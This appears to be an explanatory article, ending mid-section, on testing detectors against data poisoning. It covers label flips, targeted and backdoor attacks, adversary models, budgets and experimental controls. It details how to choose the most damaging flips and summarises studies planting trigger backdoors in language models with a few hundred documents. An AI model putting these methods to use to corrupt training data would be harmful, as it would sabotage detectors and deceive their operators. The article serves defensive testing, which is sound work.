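# Testing learned detectors against data poisoning: corrupted labels, anomalous feedback, quarantine and validation

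## What is a poisoned detector, and where can it be stopped?

A learned detector is a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) trained on labelled examples to flag harmful items. Spam filters, malware scanners, intrusion alarms and the filters that screen abusive comments or unsafe requests to AI systems all work this way. Abuse changes, so operators keep retraining their detectors on fresh examples, many of which come from outsiders: users who report messages, strangers who upload suspicious files, and vendors whose tools supply verdicts. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of this training data so that the resulting model makes the errors an adversary wants. A poisoned detector is one trained on the corrupted data. Its code is intact and it runs normally, but it draws the line between harmful and harmless items in a different place.

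*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and an attack on spam filters to 2008. Both came from researchers, but spammers have tried poisoning too. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reported from Google's own experience at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Vassilev and colleagues add a case at VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files past many antivirus engines, where someone submitted similar samples of one ransomware family to make the service misclassify that family. They consider poisoning hard to mount outside the laboratory because it requires some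 control over training, and they list three documented real cases, the third being Microsoft's chatbot Tay. However, the short list is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because an operator has to notice a poisoned detector before anyone can document it.

### The path of one record

Suppose a comment platform retrains its abuse detector on 100,000 stored comments, of which an adversary has poisoned 2,000. 10,000 of the comments are actually abusive, including all 2,000 poisoned ones, which are labeled "harmless". One of the poisoned comments is a threat against a local reporter.

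Collection comes first. Someone posts the threat, and the platform stores the text with the account and the time. Anyone who can post can add content to that store. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is unusual in computer security, because security engineers isolate systems from the outside world, while people who build datasets often invite outside data.

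The next step is labelling. The label source is the person, tool or service whose verdict becomes the training label. On this platform, it is a mix of user votes and a contractor's decisions. The adversary's accounts vote that the threat is harmless and the contractor agrees, so the record enters the store with a false label but unchanged text, which is called a label flip.

Poisoning can first be stopped at quarantine, where the platform holds suspect records out of training until they pass a check. Filters differ greatly in how they pick these records. If a poisoned record gets through, the training algorithm fits the detector to its corrupted label along with all the others. This slightly shifts the detector's boundary, and the detector then contains no separate bad record that could be removed.

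The second place to stop a poisoned detector is validation, a set of tests that the retrained detector must pass before it replaces the current one. Bursztein recommended running the old and new detectors on the same traffic to see how much has changed, and keeping a "golden dataset" of curated attacks and normal content that the new one must judge correctly.

After release, reader feedback can carry the new detector's errors into the next round of training. The detector lets through threats that resemble the poisoned ones. Readers report some of them, but those nobody reports can return in the next batch labeled as harmless comments. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar problem in industrial plants, where operators retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with its drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the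 detector miss real attacks later.

Operators can also act before or after these two stops. Bursztein advises limiting how many examples each user can contribute, which applies at collection. Vassilev and colleagues list "poison forensics", which means tracing an error back to the training records that caused it, but this comes after release, when the harm has begun.

### Two error rates

A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags. A false negative is a harmful item that it lets pass. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page, defines the false positive rate over all harmless items, and the false negative rate is the matching figure over all harmful ones:

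false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + harmless items passed)

false negative rate = false negatives / (false negatives + harmful items flagged)

Suppose the platform tests its detector on 10,000 comments with known answers, 1,000 of them abusive. The detector flags 900 of the abusive comments and 90 of the 9,000 harmless ones. Its false negative rate is 10%, its false positive rate is 1%, and its accuracy (the share of all comments it judges correctly) is 98.1%. A detector can have high accuracy and still be useless. One that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate on this set and 99% accurate in Google's example, where only 1% of items are harmful.

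An adversary may want a detector to produce false negatives, as a spammer does, or false positives, to silence a rival. Bursztein described people who use reporting tools against competitors' legitimate content.

### Poisoning, evasion and honest mistakes

In an evasion attack, the adversary rewords a threat until the existing detector passes it, without changing the detector. Poisoning happens earlier and corrupts the training data, so the detector may then err even on items that nobody has altered. A platform can be very good at recognising misspelled insults and still have no protection against false labels, so resistance to evasion and resistance to poisoning need separate tests.

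Stored labels also contain honest mistakes, because moderators get tired and sarcasm is hard to judge. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) defines honest and hostile noise so that they differ in only one respect. In both, each example independently becomes open to tampering with a constant probability η, below one half. Random classification noise always flips the labels of these examples. Under malicious classification noise, an adversary chooses whether to flip each one, and can base the choice on earlier examples and manipulations.

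If η is 2%, about 2,000 of the platform's 100,000 records are randomly exposed to corruption. Only about 200 of these are abusive comments, since abuse makes up a tenth of the data. Random noise flips the labels of those 200 and of some 1,800 harmless comments, so the errors push the decision boundary in both directions. The malicious adversary can flip the 200 and leave the 1,800 alone. The platform's adversary is stronger because it also chooses the records. All 2,000 of its flips land on abusive comments, corrupting a fifth of the examples from which the detector has to learn what abuse looks like.

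Attacks in the literature do concentrate like this. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) examined FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images. The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Of 1,500 flips meant to make a classifier mistake dogs for cats, 1,416 were on pictures of dogs, and 1,499 changed the label to "cat". The same number of random flips would have relabelled about 150 dogs. A filter that works well against random mistakes may do better or much worse against a deliberate pattern, so that case needs a separate test.

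### Three aims

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) classifies poisoning attacks by how they affect the trained model's predictions. An attacker may want to reduce accuracy overall, cause errors on chosen targets, or plant a backdoor.

General loss means that the detector fails on as many items as possible, until it is no longer worth running. Flipping labels is a simple way to cause this, though Vassilev and colleagues note that it may require poisoning a large percentage of the records. General loss is the easiest of the three aims to notice, because it lowers the standard scores, and an ordinary test before release will usually show the drop.

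An adversary with chosen targets wants the detector to misjudge a few specific items and otherwise work normally. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) measures an item's robustness to this attack as the smallest number of training labels that must be changed to move the item into the class the adversary wants. Ordinary tests are poor at finding such damage. If the platform's adversary had ten targets, all among the 1,000 abusive test comments described above, the false negative rate would rise from 10% to at most 11%. If none of the ten were in the test set, the rate might not change.

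Poisoning can make a detector misjudge chosen targets while barely changing its overall score. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, studied malware detectors whose training labels come from antivirus verdicts, with 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets. After poisoning, the detectors misjudged 92.08% of the targets on average, passing malware and flagging harmless software. The F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items flagged with the share of flags that are right, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points on average. The poisoned files made up 0.06% of the training data per target. The same share would be 60 records on the comment platform, though the malware figure may not hold for comments.

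A backdoor makes the detector err only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be an odd phrase in a comment or a faint pattern across a picture. The adversary has to act first on the training data and later on the item to be judged, so a backdoor partly resembles evasion. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both. The poisoned training records usually contain the trigger too, but FLIP changes only their labels, so *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes it with the attacks that modify labels alone. When Dey and Islam ran FLIP with 3% of labels flipped, the classifier labeled 99.7% of truck pictures with the trigger as "deer", and accuracy on normal pictures dropped by about three points. An operator might well notice that drop but could not tell from it that trucks or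 a trigger were involved.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared label flipping with backdoors on two datasets. Flipping visibly lowered the standard scores, while backdoors succeeded almost every time, often without lowering those scores. Models with better scores on clean data were not reliably more secure. A test therefore also needs to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of the adversary's chosen targets that the retrained detector misjudges as the adversary intended. For a backdoor, the targets are items that carry the trigger.

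### Why the experiment is offline

On a live platform, nobody has a list of the poisoned records. An operator who quarantines 5,000 comments can inspect them and count the poisoned ones, but does not know how many others got through, so cannot work out what fraction the filter caught.

An offline experiment supplies the list. The experimenter takes stored data and a copy of the pipeline, corrupts a bounded set of records, writes down which ones, and then runs quarantine, training and validation on the copy. No false votes go to a real platform and no altered files to a real scanning service. (Yang and colleagues left this pattern in one part of their work, when they submitted 60 modified files to VirusTotal itself; the figures above come from a controlled set-up with 13 antivirus engines.)

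A test can vary the amount of corruption. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) adds adversarial malware samples to a classifier's training data, labels them with an independent classifier, and varies the fraction labeled incorrectly. When that fraction is 0, every added sample is correctly labeled malicious, so the detector gets more correct training data. When it is 1, every added sample is labeled benign, which is the most poisoning those samples can do. A test can also vary the adversary's knowledge and budget.

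Suppose the platform's filter holds back 5,000 of the 100,000 records, a quarantine rate of 5%, and the operator finds from the list that 1,500 of them are poisoned. The filter has caught 1,500 of the 2,000 poisoned records, a catch rate of 75%. The residual poison is the other 500, about 0.5% of the 95,000 records that go on to training. The filter has also held back 3,500 of the 98,000 clean records, or 3.6%. Without the list, the operator would know only the quarantine rate.

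The experimenter still has to train the detector and see what it does, and for that one run is not enough. Dey and Islam trained the same image classifier by the same recipe on clean labels, on poisoned labels, and on poisoned labels after a filter had deleted 2,981 suspect pictures. For the attack on trucks they got:

| Training data | Accuracy on normal pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
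| Clean labels | 92.57% | 0.1% |
| Poisoned, no filter | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Poisoned, after the filter | 92.23% | 0.20% |

The clean run provides the baseline for the attack success rate. With dogs and cats, a classifier trained without false labels still classified 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats, because the two look alike. An attack success rate of 6% on that pair would therefore mean that the attack had failed.

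The list has to stay with whoever scores the test, because even a hint from it can make a defence look better than it is. In the dog-and-cat attack, SPECTRE, a published filter, had to delete half of every class to catch 85% of the poisoned pictures. When Dey and Islam supplied the adversary's target class, which a real defender would not know, SPECTRE caught 83% and deleted only 1,739 clean pictures.

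The list records only what the experimenter changed, so it also misses any honest mistakes or older poison already in the stored labels. Some of the 3,500 "clean" comments that the platform's filter held back could be mislabeled, in which case the filter was right to hold them back but the score counts it as wrong.

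## What may the adversary know, control and spend?

The comment platform's adversary got 2,000 false labels into 100,000 records. The difficulty of the test also depends on what the adversary knew. An adversary who picked the comments blindly may have done little harm, while one who had the training data and the platform's code could have tried thousands of choices offline and kept the most harmful. In *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on poisoning, Cinà criticises researchers for unfairly comparing attacks that rest on quite different assumptions about the attacker. Comparisons of defences have the same problem, because a filter tested against an ignorant adversary can look better than one tested against an expert. The experimenter therefore has to define the adversary as a list of settings before the test begins.

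### The FAIL model

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed such a list. Its four entries are features, algorithm, instances and leverage:

- Features are the properties that the detector uses, such as the words of a comment or the age of an account. The experimenter states which of them the adversary knows.
- Algorithm covers what the adversary knows about the training method and its parameters.
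- Instances are the labelled training records that the adversary has.
- Leverage is the set of features that the adversary can change. Someone may know that the platform uses account age and still have no way to make a new account older.

Published work often doesn't specify what the adversary may know, control or spend. Of nine attacks that Suciu and colleagues examined, six set no limit on which features the adversary could change.

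They then tested how much each entry matters, using their own poisoning attack, StingRay. The adversary wants the detector to misclassify one chosen item, the target. It takes records that already have the label it wants the target to receive and gives them some of the target's features. It tries the attack on its own copy of the detector and inserts the records into the real training data only if the attempt succeeds. The less the adversary knows, the less its copy resembles the real detector.

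One victim model was Drebin, an Android malware detector, which was attacked 1,717 times. The other was a small neural network that classified CIFAR-10 images, with 100 targets. The table shows the share of targets for which both the rehearsal and the real attack succeeded.

| Limit on the adversary | Malware detector | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% |
| Some features hidden (two levels) | 3%, 12% | 63%, 71% |
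| Different algorithm or parameters (two versions) | 33%, 35% | 65%, 67% |
| Part of the training set known | 27% (a tenth known) | 68% (70% known) |
| Some features unchangeable | 32% | 70%, 71%, 78% |

Hiding features from the adversary weakened the malware attack most. When the adversary knew only a fifth of the 545,333 features, 79% of its rehearsals succeeded, but only 3% of the attacks worked on the real detector. With three fifths known, the figures were 77% and 12%. Hiding features barely affected the image attack, where the experimenters hid the borders of the pictures. They concluded that borders contain little that is specific to any one picture.

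The malware attack also weakened when the adversary knew fewer training records. Its success rate fell to between 21% and 29% when the adversary had none of the detector's training apps and had to collect its own. Suciu and colleagues think the poison needs support from the honest records that the adversary started from, so it has less effect if the victim never trained on them.

In the leverage test on malware, the adversary could change only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. These are about 40% of all features, and the attack's success rate fell from 50% to 32%. On images, the success rate rose to 78% when the adversary could change only three quarters of each picture. The experimenters took this as a sign that the restriction made the poison more potent, but that seems doubtful with only 100 targets. Even when the adversary had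 full knowledge, 78% of rehearsals succeeded compared with 70% of real attacks, and the two differed only by random variation in training, so chance could easily produce a gap of eight points here.

Limits on what the adversary could influence mattered more in two other systems. One used Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software flaws attackers would exploit. The adversary could post tweets but could not edit the databases, and its attacks succeeded 6% of the time even when it had full knowledge. The other system predicted which organisations would suffer a data breach. Attacks on that system succeeded 5% of the time when the adversary could influence few of the features and 63% of the time when it could influence more.

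These results come from one attack on fairly simple models, and the kinds of knowledge ranked differently in importance for malware and for images. An operator therefore cannot assume that secrecy will protect a new detector. It makes sense to test first against an adversary with full knowledge, to learn the worst case, and then remove one entry of that knowledge at a time. These tests can show whether a filter works only while the adversary doesn't know the features, which the operator should find out before an employee leaves with the feature list.

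### Labels and the defence

Leverage in the FAIL model covers the adversary's control over features, so the experimenter has to state separately how much control the adversary has over labels. StingRay's adversary cannot set labels, so it submits files and hopes the label source will mark them as harmless. The adversary in a label-flip experiment can change labels but cannot submit files.

*Diversity Matters* (2026), a study of backdoors, shows that a short statement can answer most of these questions. Its adversary has the clean training set and may use a publicly available model to choose which records to poison. It knows nothing about the victim's model or training procedure. It may add the trigger to a limited number of records and relabel them as its target class, but it cannot interfere with the training itself.

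A test of quarantine or validation also needs to specify what the adversary knows about the defence. An adversary can know every feature and training record without knowing that a filter exists. Suppose the platform holds back all votes from accounts less than 30 days old. An adversary unaware of the rule will lose most of its votes. One that knows account age matters will guess at a safe age, and one that knows the exact threshold will wait 31 days. The same filter could therefore catch nearly all of the adversary's votes or almost none, depending on what the adversary knows.

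An adversary may know a defence's method, its thresholds, and the trusted set (the independently checked records) on which it relies, and these are worth considering separately. The trusted set is easy to overlook. Suciu and colleagues found that one published defence, which rejects training records that lower the detector's test scores, assumed that the training set was secret, and that its designers had not tested it against an adversary who was well informed in other ways. An adaptive attacker, who designs the corruption to pass a known filter, is much harder to defend against and requires separate tests.

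### Units of budget

The budget is the stated limit on what the adversary may corrupt. Here is the attack on the comment platform in five different units, supposing that the adversary has ten targets and that each account can contribute 20 comments:

| Unit | Size of the attack | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training set | 2% | The class of the corrupted records |
| Count | 2,000 records | The amount of honest data |
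| Share of one class | 20% of abusive comments | How closely the records resemble the targets |
| Records per target | 200 | Whether one record can serve several targets |
| Accounts | 100 | The price of an account |

Measuring poison as a share of the training data makes datasets of different sizes look comparable, while a count of poisoned records better reflects the adversary's work. One attack can be larger than another by count but smaller by share. Suciu and colleagues allowed up to 425 poisoned apps per target on the malware detector, about 0.5% of its training data. For the breach predictor they allowed only 50 records, but that was more than 4% of its training set of 1,146 organisations.

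Such a cap also affects the measured success rate. The average attack on the malware detector used 77 apps, and most of the failed attacks had reached the limit of 425, so a larger budget might have raised the 50% rate.

Poisoned records per target is the natural measure when the adversary wants a few specific errors. Yang and colleagues' malware poisoning took 0.06% of the training data per target. Ten targets would take 0.6% if each needed its own poisoned records, though similar targets could share some.

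Accounts are often the resource an operator can limit. If the platform cut each account's contribution from 20 comments to five, as Bursztein's advice on limiting users suggests, the same attack would need 400 accounts. The share of poisoned data would stay the same, so a test that counts only records would not show the benefit. Time can also limit an adversary, who may be able to sustain an attack for only a week.

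Effort, which includes money, computing time and work that comes to nothing, is the hardest unit to measure. The longer technical report of the same name, *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), gives a rare count of the failed work. The experimenters planned 25,482 altered apps but could not produce valid files for 5,850 of them. They submitted the other 19,632 to VirusTotal for labelling. Of these, 11,847 were made from apps that VirusTotal still considered harmless, and 10,536 of those altered versions (89%) passed as harmless too. An adversary limited to 1,000 submissions may therefore end up with fewer than 900 useful records. The experimenter has to say whether the budget limits attempts or the poisoned records that reach the store.

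### One percent of what?

Harmful items are usually a minority, which makes a percentage of the whole dataset misleading. Take 10,000 records, 1,000 of them malicious, and let the adversary flip 100 malicious records to "harmless". It has corrupted 1% of the data but 10% of the malicious class. If all the flips fall in one class, then

share of the class corrupted = share of the dataset corrupted / share of the dataset that belongs to the class

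or 1% / 10% = 10% in this case. The detector now has 900 correctly labelled malicious examples. The records labelled "harmless" number 9,100, of which only 1.1% are wrong.

Flips in the other direction also affect the smaller class more. If the adversary relabels 100 harmless records as malicious, the harmless class loses only 1.1% of its 9,000 records, but 9% of the 1,100 records now labeled malicious are harmless.

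An attacker can concentrate the flips further. If the malicious class consists of five families of 200 samples each, 100 flips can mislabel half of one family. If only 1% of the records were malicious, the same 100 flips would relabel every malicious example. Testing budgets of 1%, 5% and 10% on such data would teach an experimenter nothing about the attacks that matter, because even the smallest budget could relabel the whole class.

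Comparing poison budgets across datasets can also mislead, because class sizes differ. *SAGE* (2026), a study of a method for removing poison, used 500 poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10 and 250 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes. The second budget is smaller both as a count and as a share of the training set (0.25% against 1%). But CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class and Tiny ImageNet has 500. If the poison all went into one class, it would be equivalent to a tenth of that class in CIFAR-10 and half of it in Tiny ImageNet.

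### The near-constant count

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) challenged the use of percentages to describe how much training text an adversary controls. Earlier work had assumed a fixed share, for example 0.1%, but for a large language model that is an implausible amount of writing for an adversary to control.

The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random places, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

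The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. To check for it, the team measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a standard score for how hard a text is to predict. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. Training the largest models on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest made hardly any difference. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the dataset for the 13-billion-parameter model. Under the older assumption that an adversary must control 0.1% of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken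 about 155,000 documents of that length.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned finished models, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000.

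The near-constant figure of 250 does not apply to every training setup. On sets of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoors in several tests. Souly and colleagues note that they tried only a narrow range of backdoors and did not establish whether these would survive realistic safety training afterwards.

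Detector tests that set the amount of poisoned data as a percentage can overlook attacks that need few records. With a million records, a test that starts at 1% starts at 10,000 poisoned ones. If 250 would be enough, the test omits the attack that an adversary is most likely to be able to carry out, and a filter that easily detects 10,000 poisoned records may well miss 250.

### Why label flips may behave differently

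The result need not hold for label flips in a detector, where success can depend on the share of labels flipped rather than the number. Suppose a very crude detector flags a phrase if most of the stored comments containing it are labelled "abusive". If 100 stored comments contain a certain threat and all are correctly labelled, an adversary who flips 60 of the labels stops the detector from flagging the threat, because only 40 "abusive" labels remain. If the store grows to 1,000 correctly labelled comments with that threat, the same 60 flips leave 940 correct labels, and the adversary would need at least 500 flips.

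A backdoor trigger is different because honest data does not contain it. If the adversary invents a phrase that nobody else uses and labels it "harmless", that single record determines how this detector classifies the phrase, however large the store becomes, because honest records about other phrases do not contradict it. Real detectors are less crude, but they too are affected differently by poison that conflicts with honest examples and poison that resembles none of them. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) deals with the extreme case in theory, where a backdoor needs only one poisoned record.

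Souly and colleagues suggest another explanation for their result: larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. A detector that stays the same size while its data grows would not have this offsetting effect. But model size cannot fully explain the result, because the number of poisoned examples also mattered most in the fine-tuning tests, where the data grew and the model stayed the same.

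The adversary's aim matters as well. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at general loss of quality in language models, with no trigger involved. They found that the damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share:

damage ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

Here damage is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. Both constants changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues had to poison larger shares of the data than backdoor studies do because they were measuring overall damage. If an adversary wants a detector to fail on all kinds of input, the number of poisoned examples needed probably also grows with the size of the training set.

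Even for language models, neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is enough by itself to predict the effect of poisoning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) kept 600 poisoned fine-tuning examples fixed and added clean ones. The planted persona at first became stronger, and it was strongest at intermediate shares of poison. Longer training on a bigger set did not explain this. With 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, the model showed the persona 77.3% of the time, but with 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples and the same number of training steps, it did so only 7.7% of the time. The persona almost never appeared when the clean data consisted of general instructions instead of examples similar to the poison.

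A good defence could also change how the number of poisoned records an attacker needs grows with the size of the training set. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to judge an item correctly, then no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned records in a training set of N. At that level, a random sample of n records contains about one poisoned record on average, so the learner can no longer count on a clean sample. With n = 100, the limit is on the order of 100 poisoned records in 10,000 and 1,000 in 100,000. This is a conjecture about the best possible defence, so it does not conflict with a constant number of poisoned records being enough against models trained without a defence. If it is right, adding honest data can help a detector tolerate more poisoned records, but only if the operator's defence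 makes use of that data.

An experimenter can test whether the harm to a detector depends on the number of flipped labels or their share of the dataset by varying the number of flips and the dataset size separately. For the comment platform, the three runs could use 2,000 flips in 100,000 records, 2,000 in a million, and 20,000 in a million, with the same proportion of abusive comments in each. The number matters if the second run does as much harm as the first, and the share matters if only the third does.

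## How is bounded label corruption injected, and how much harm does it do?

A label-flip experiment changes labels and leaves everything else alone. The experimenter picks at most B training records, gives them the wrong label, retrains the detector and measures how much worse it has become. B is the budget, here a count of records. There are eight steps:

1. Split the records into a training set and a test set before touching any label.
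2. Lock the test set, so that its labels stay clean for the whole experiment.
3. Fix the budget B.
4. Select the records to flip, by a rule chosen in advance.
5. Flip their labels and leave their content unchanged.
6. Log every flip: the record, its old and new label, the selection rule and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).
7. Retrain the detector from scratch, with the settings used for the clean data.
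8. Repeat everything with new seeds, and report the spread of the results as well as the average.

### Split first, flip second

If the experimenter flips labels before splitting the data, some of the false labels end up in the test set, and correct verdicts on those examples count as errors. With a tenth of the test labels wrong, a perfect detector would score only 90%.

This may have happened to Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*. They trained eight kinds of malware detector on 85% of a set of 216,352 Windows programs, then flipped 10% and later 20% of the labels in each class, at random. They write that they left the test data alone, but their results don't fit a clean test set. Accuracy, precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of positive items that the detector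 finds) together determine how many of the test items count as positive:

share positive = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1/precision − 1))

Without flips, the share of positive test labels calculated from each of the eight detectors' figures is about 35%. This matches the share of harmless programs in the data, so "positive" seems to mean harmless here. The calculated share rises to 38% for all eight detectors when 10% of labels are flipped, and to 41% for seven of the eight when 20% are flipped. It should have stayed at 35% if only training labels were flipped, but 38% and 41% are the values expected if 10% and 20% of each class in the test set were flipped too.

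The accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 92.3% to 83.3% when 10% of the labels were wrong. But a detector unharmed by the flips would have scored only about 84% on a test set with a tenth of its labels flipped. Most of the apparent damage to this model could therefore be measurement error.

Duplicates can also let training data affect the test. Pontes, Feitosa and colleagues (2023), in *Ataques de Mudança de Rótulo no Contexto da Detecção de Malwares Android*, used seven public sets of Android apps in which 27% to 85% of the samples were duplicates. If copies of one app fall on both sides of the split, the detector can score well by recalling them. If the experimenter flips the label on one copy in the training set while five others keep the right label, the flip probably does very little. The experimenter should put all copies of a record on the same side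 of the split and log how many of them were flipped.

The last step guards against chance, which affects the choice of test records, the labels the rule flips and the outcome of training. In an experiment by Aryal and colleagues, one detector's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 67.0% when 10% of labels were flipped, but only to 75.4% when 20% were. They attribute this to the flips being unguided, but they seem to have run each condition only once, so it could just as well be random variation.

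### Which labels to flip

The same budget can do very different amounts of harm depending on which records the adversary picks. The simplest rule is to pick at random. Suppose the comment platform's experimenter flips 2,000 of the 100,000 labels this way. In any group of similar comments, about 98% of the labels stay correct, so a detector that follows the majority still classifies those comments correctly.

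An adversary who wants abuse to get through will flip only the labels of abusive comments. This matters most where the classes overlap, as with a kind of joke that is abusive 60% of the time. If all 2,000 flips fall on the 10,000 abusive comments, a fifth of them become "harmless", and the share of these jokes labelled abusive drops from 60% to 48%. Most of the jokes are now labelled harmless, so the detector will tend to pass them all. If the same number of flips were spread at random across all comments, the share would be 59.6%.

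The adversary can also concentrate on one subpopulation, a group of records that resemble each other. Say 300 of the abusive comments are threats against reporters. Flipping only 200 labels would mislabel two thirds of them, and a detector that can tell these threats from other abuse will learn to let them through. As with single targets, the overall error rates barely change, so the experimenter has to define the subpopulation before the attack and measure its error rate separately. A detector whose features cannot distinguish these threats from other threats may resist the attack, because the correctly labelled threats outnumber the mislabelled ones.

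Optimised selection is the strongest rule for choosing which labels to flip. The adversary searches for the set of flips that will do the most damage after the operator retrains the detector.

### The two-level problem

To know how harmful a set of flips is, the adversary has to work out what detector it would produce. That makes the search a two-level problem, in which each candidate answer to the outer question requires solving an inner one:

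outer level: choose F, with at most B records, to maximise Loss(w(F), V)

inner level: w(F) = the w that minimises Loss(w, D with the labels in F flipped)

D is the training set, F is the set of records whose labels the adversary flips, and w is the detector's parameters. The loss increases as the detector's outputs get worse. V is a separate set of correctly labelled records on which the adversary measures the damage. The operator trains the detector to minimize the loss on the corrupted data. The adversary chooses F so that this training produces the detector with the highest loss on V.

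V must be separate from the experimenter's test set. If the search used the test items, it would find flips that hurt performance on those items in particular, and the experiment would exaggerate the harm. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, gave their adversary a validation set separate from the test set. To study the worst case, they also assumed that the adversary had perfect knowledge of the training data, the features and the algorithm.

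The formula treats all flips as equally hard to make. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) allows each record's flip a different weight and limits the total weight, which would suit a platform where some labels take one false vote to change and others take fifty. In the paper's experiments, though, every flip had the same weight.

Trying every set of flips is impractical because there are more than 7 × 10^30 ways to choose 20 records out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried it on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month. No known method always finds the best set quickly. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) classes the task as NP-hard, which in practice means that the computation needed for an exact solution grows very rapidly with the size of the dataset.

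Adversaries therefore use approximate searches. Paudice and colleagues used a greedy search, which adds the most harmful single flip in each round. To find that flip, it flips one label, retrains, measures the loss on V and restores the label, then repeats this for every other remaining record. Choosing 20 flips among 100 records this way takes 1,810 training runs, instead of about 5 × 10^20 to try every combination. The search never reverses an earlier flip, and it can miss two flips that are harmless alone but damaging together. One of the attacks by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues addresses this weakness by building up groups of flips whose effects are correlated.

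Even a greedy search takes too much computation on large datasets. Choosing 2,000 flips among the platform's 100,000 comments would require about 198 million training runs. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's method, ALFA, avoids testing records one at a time. It looks for false labels that the clean detector would fit badly but the corrupted detector would fit well. The program holds the flips constant while it trains the detector, then holds the detector constant while it picks better flips, and repeats until nothing changes, usually after five to ten rounds. On 300 records this took about three seconds.

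All these searches give a lower bound on the worst possible harm. If the 50 flips ALFA chooses don't harm a detector, a different set of 50 may still harm it.

### Three controls

Suppose the adversary flips 2,000 chosen abusive comments and the detector's false negative rate comes out at 25%. That number means little without other runs to compare it with. The figures here are invented:

| Run | False negative rate | Explanation it tests |
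|---|---|---|
| No flips | 10% | The detector would have missed this much abuse anyway |
| 2,000 random flips | 11% | Any 2,000 wrong labels would do the same harm |
| The same 2,000 records deleted | 13% | The detector only suffered from having fewer examples of abuse |
| 2,000 chosen flips | 25% | |

The run without flips should use the same split and training settings as the attack, so that poisoning is the only difference between them. Comparing the attack with random flips shows how much the choice of records added to the harm. It helps to do two random runs, because 2,000 flips across the whole dataset change the labels of only about 200 abusive comments. A second run with all 2,000 random flips among abusive comments would separate the effect of targeting that class from the effect of selecting the most damaging comments within it.

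The least obvious control is to delete the same records instead of flipping their labels. A flip removes a correct example and adds a false one, while deletion only removes the correct example. In the invented figures, losing the examples explains three points of the 15-point rise, and the false labels explain the other twelve. The deletion run also provides a benchmark for quarantine, because a filter that caught all the poison and held back no clean records would leave the same training set. No filter that only removes records could choose them more accurately, so a realistic target for the defence is 13% rather than 10%.

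Xiao, Xiao and Eckert included random flips but no deletion. Paudice and colleagues included neither. They ran their greedy attack on a linear classifier with three datasets, using 100 training records and ten random splits for each. With 20% of the labels flipped, the average error rate was 2.8 times as high as before on breast cancer records, 4.5 times on spam and 6.0 times on telling handwritten 1s from 7s. This is serious harm, but without a random control we can't tell from these figures how much of it came from the attack's choice of which labels to flip.

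### Chosen flips against random ones

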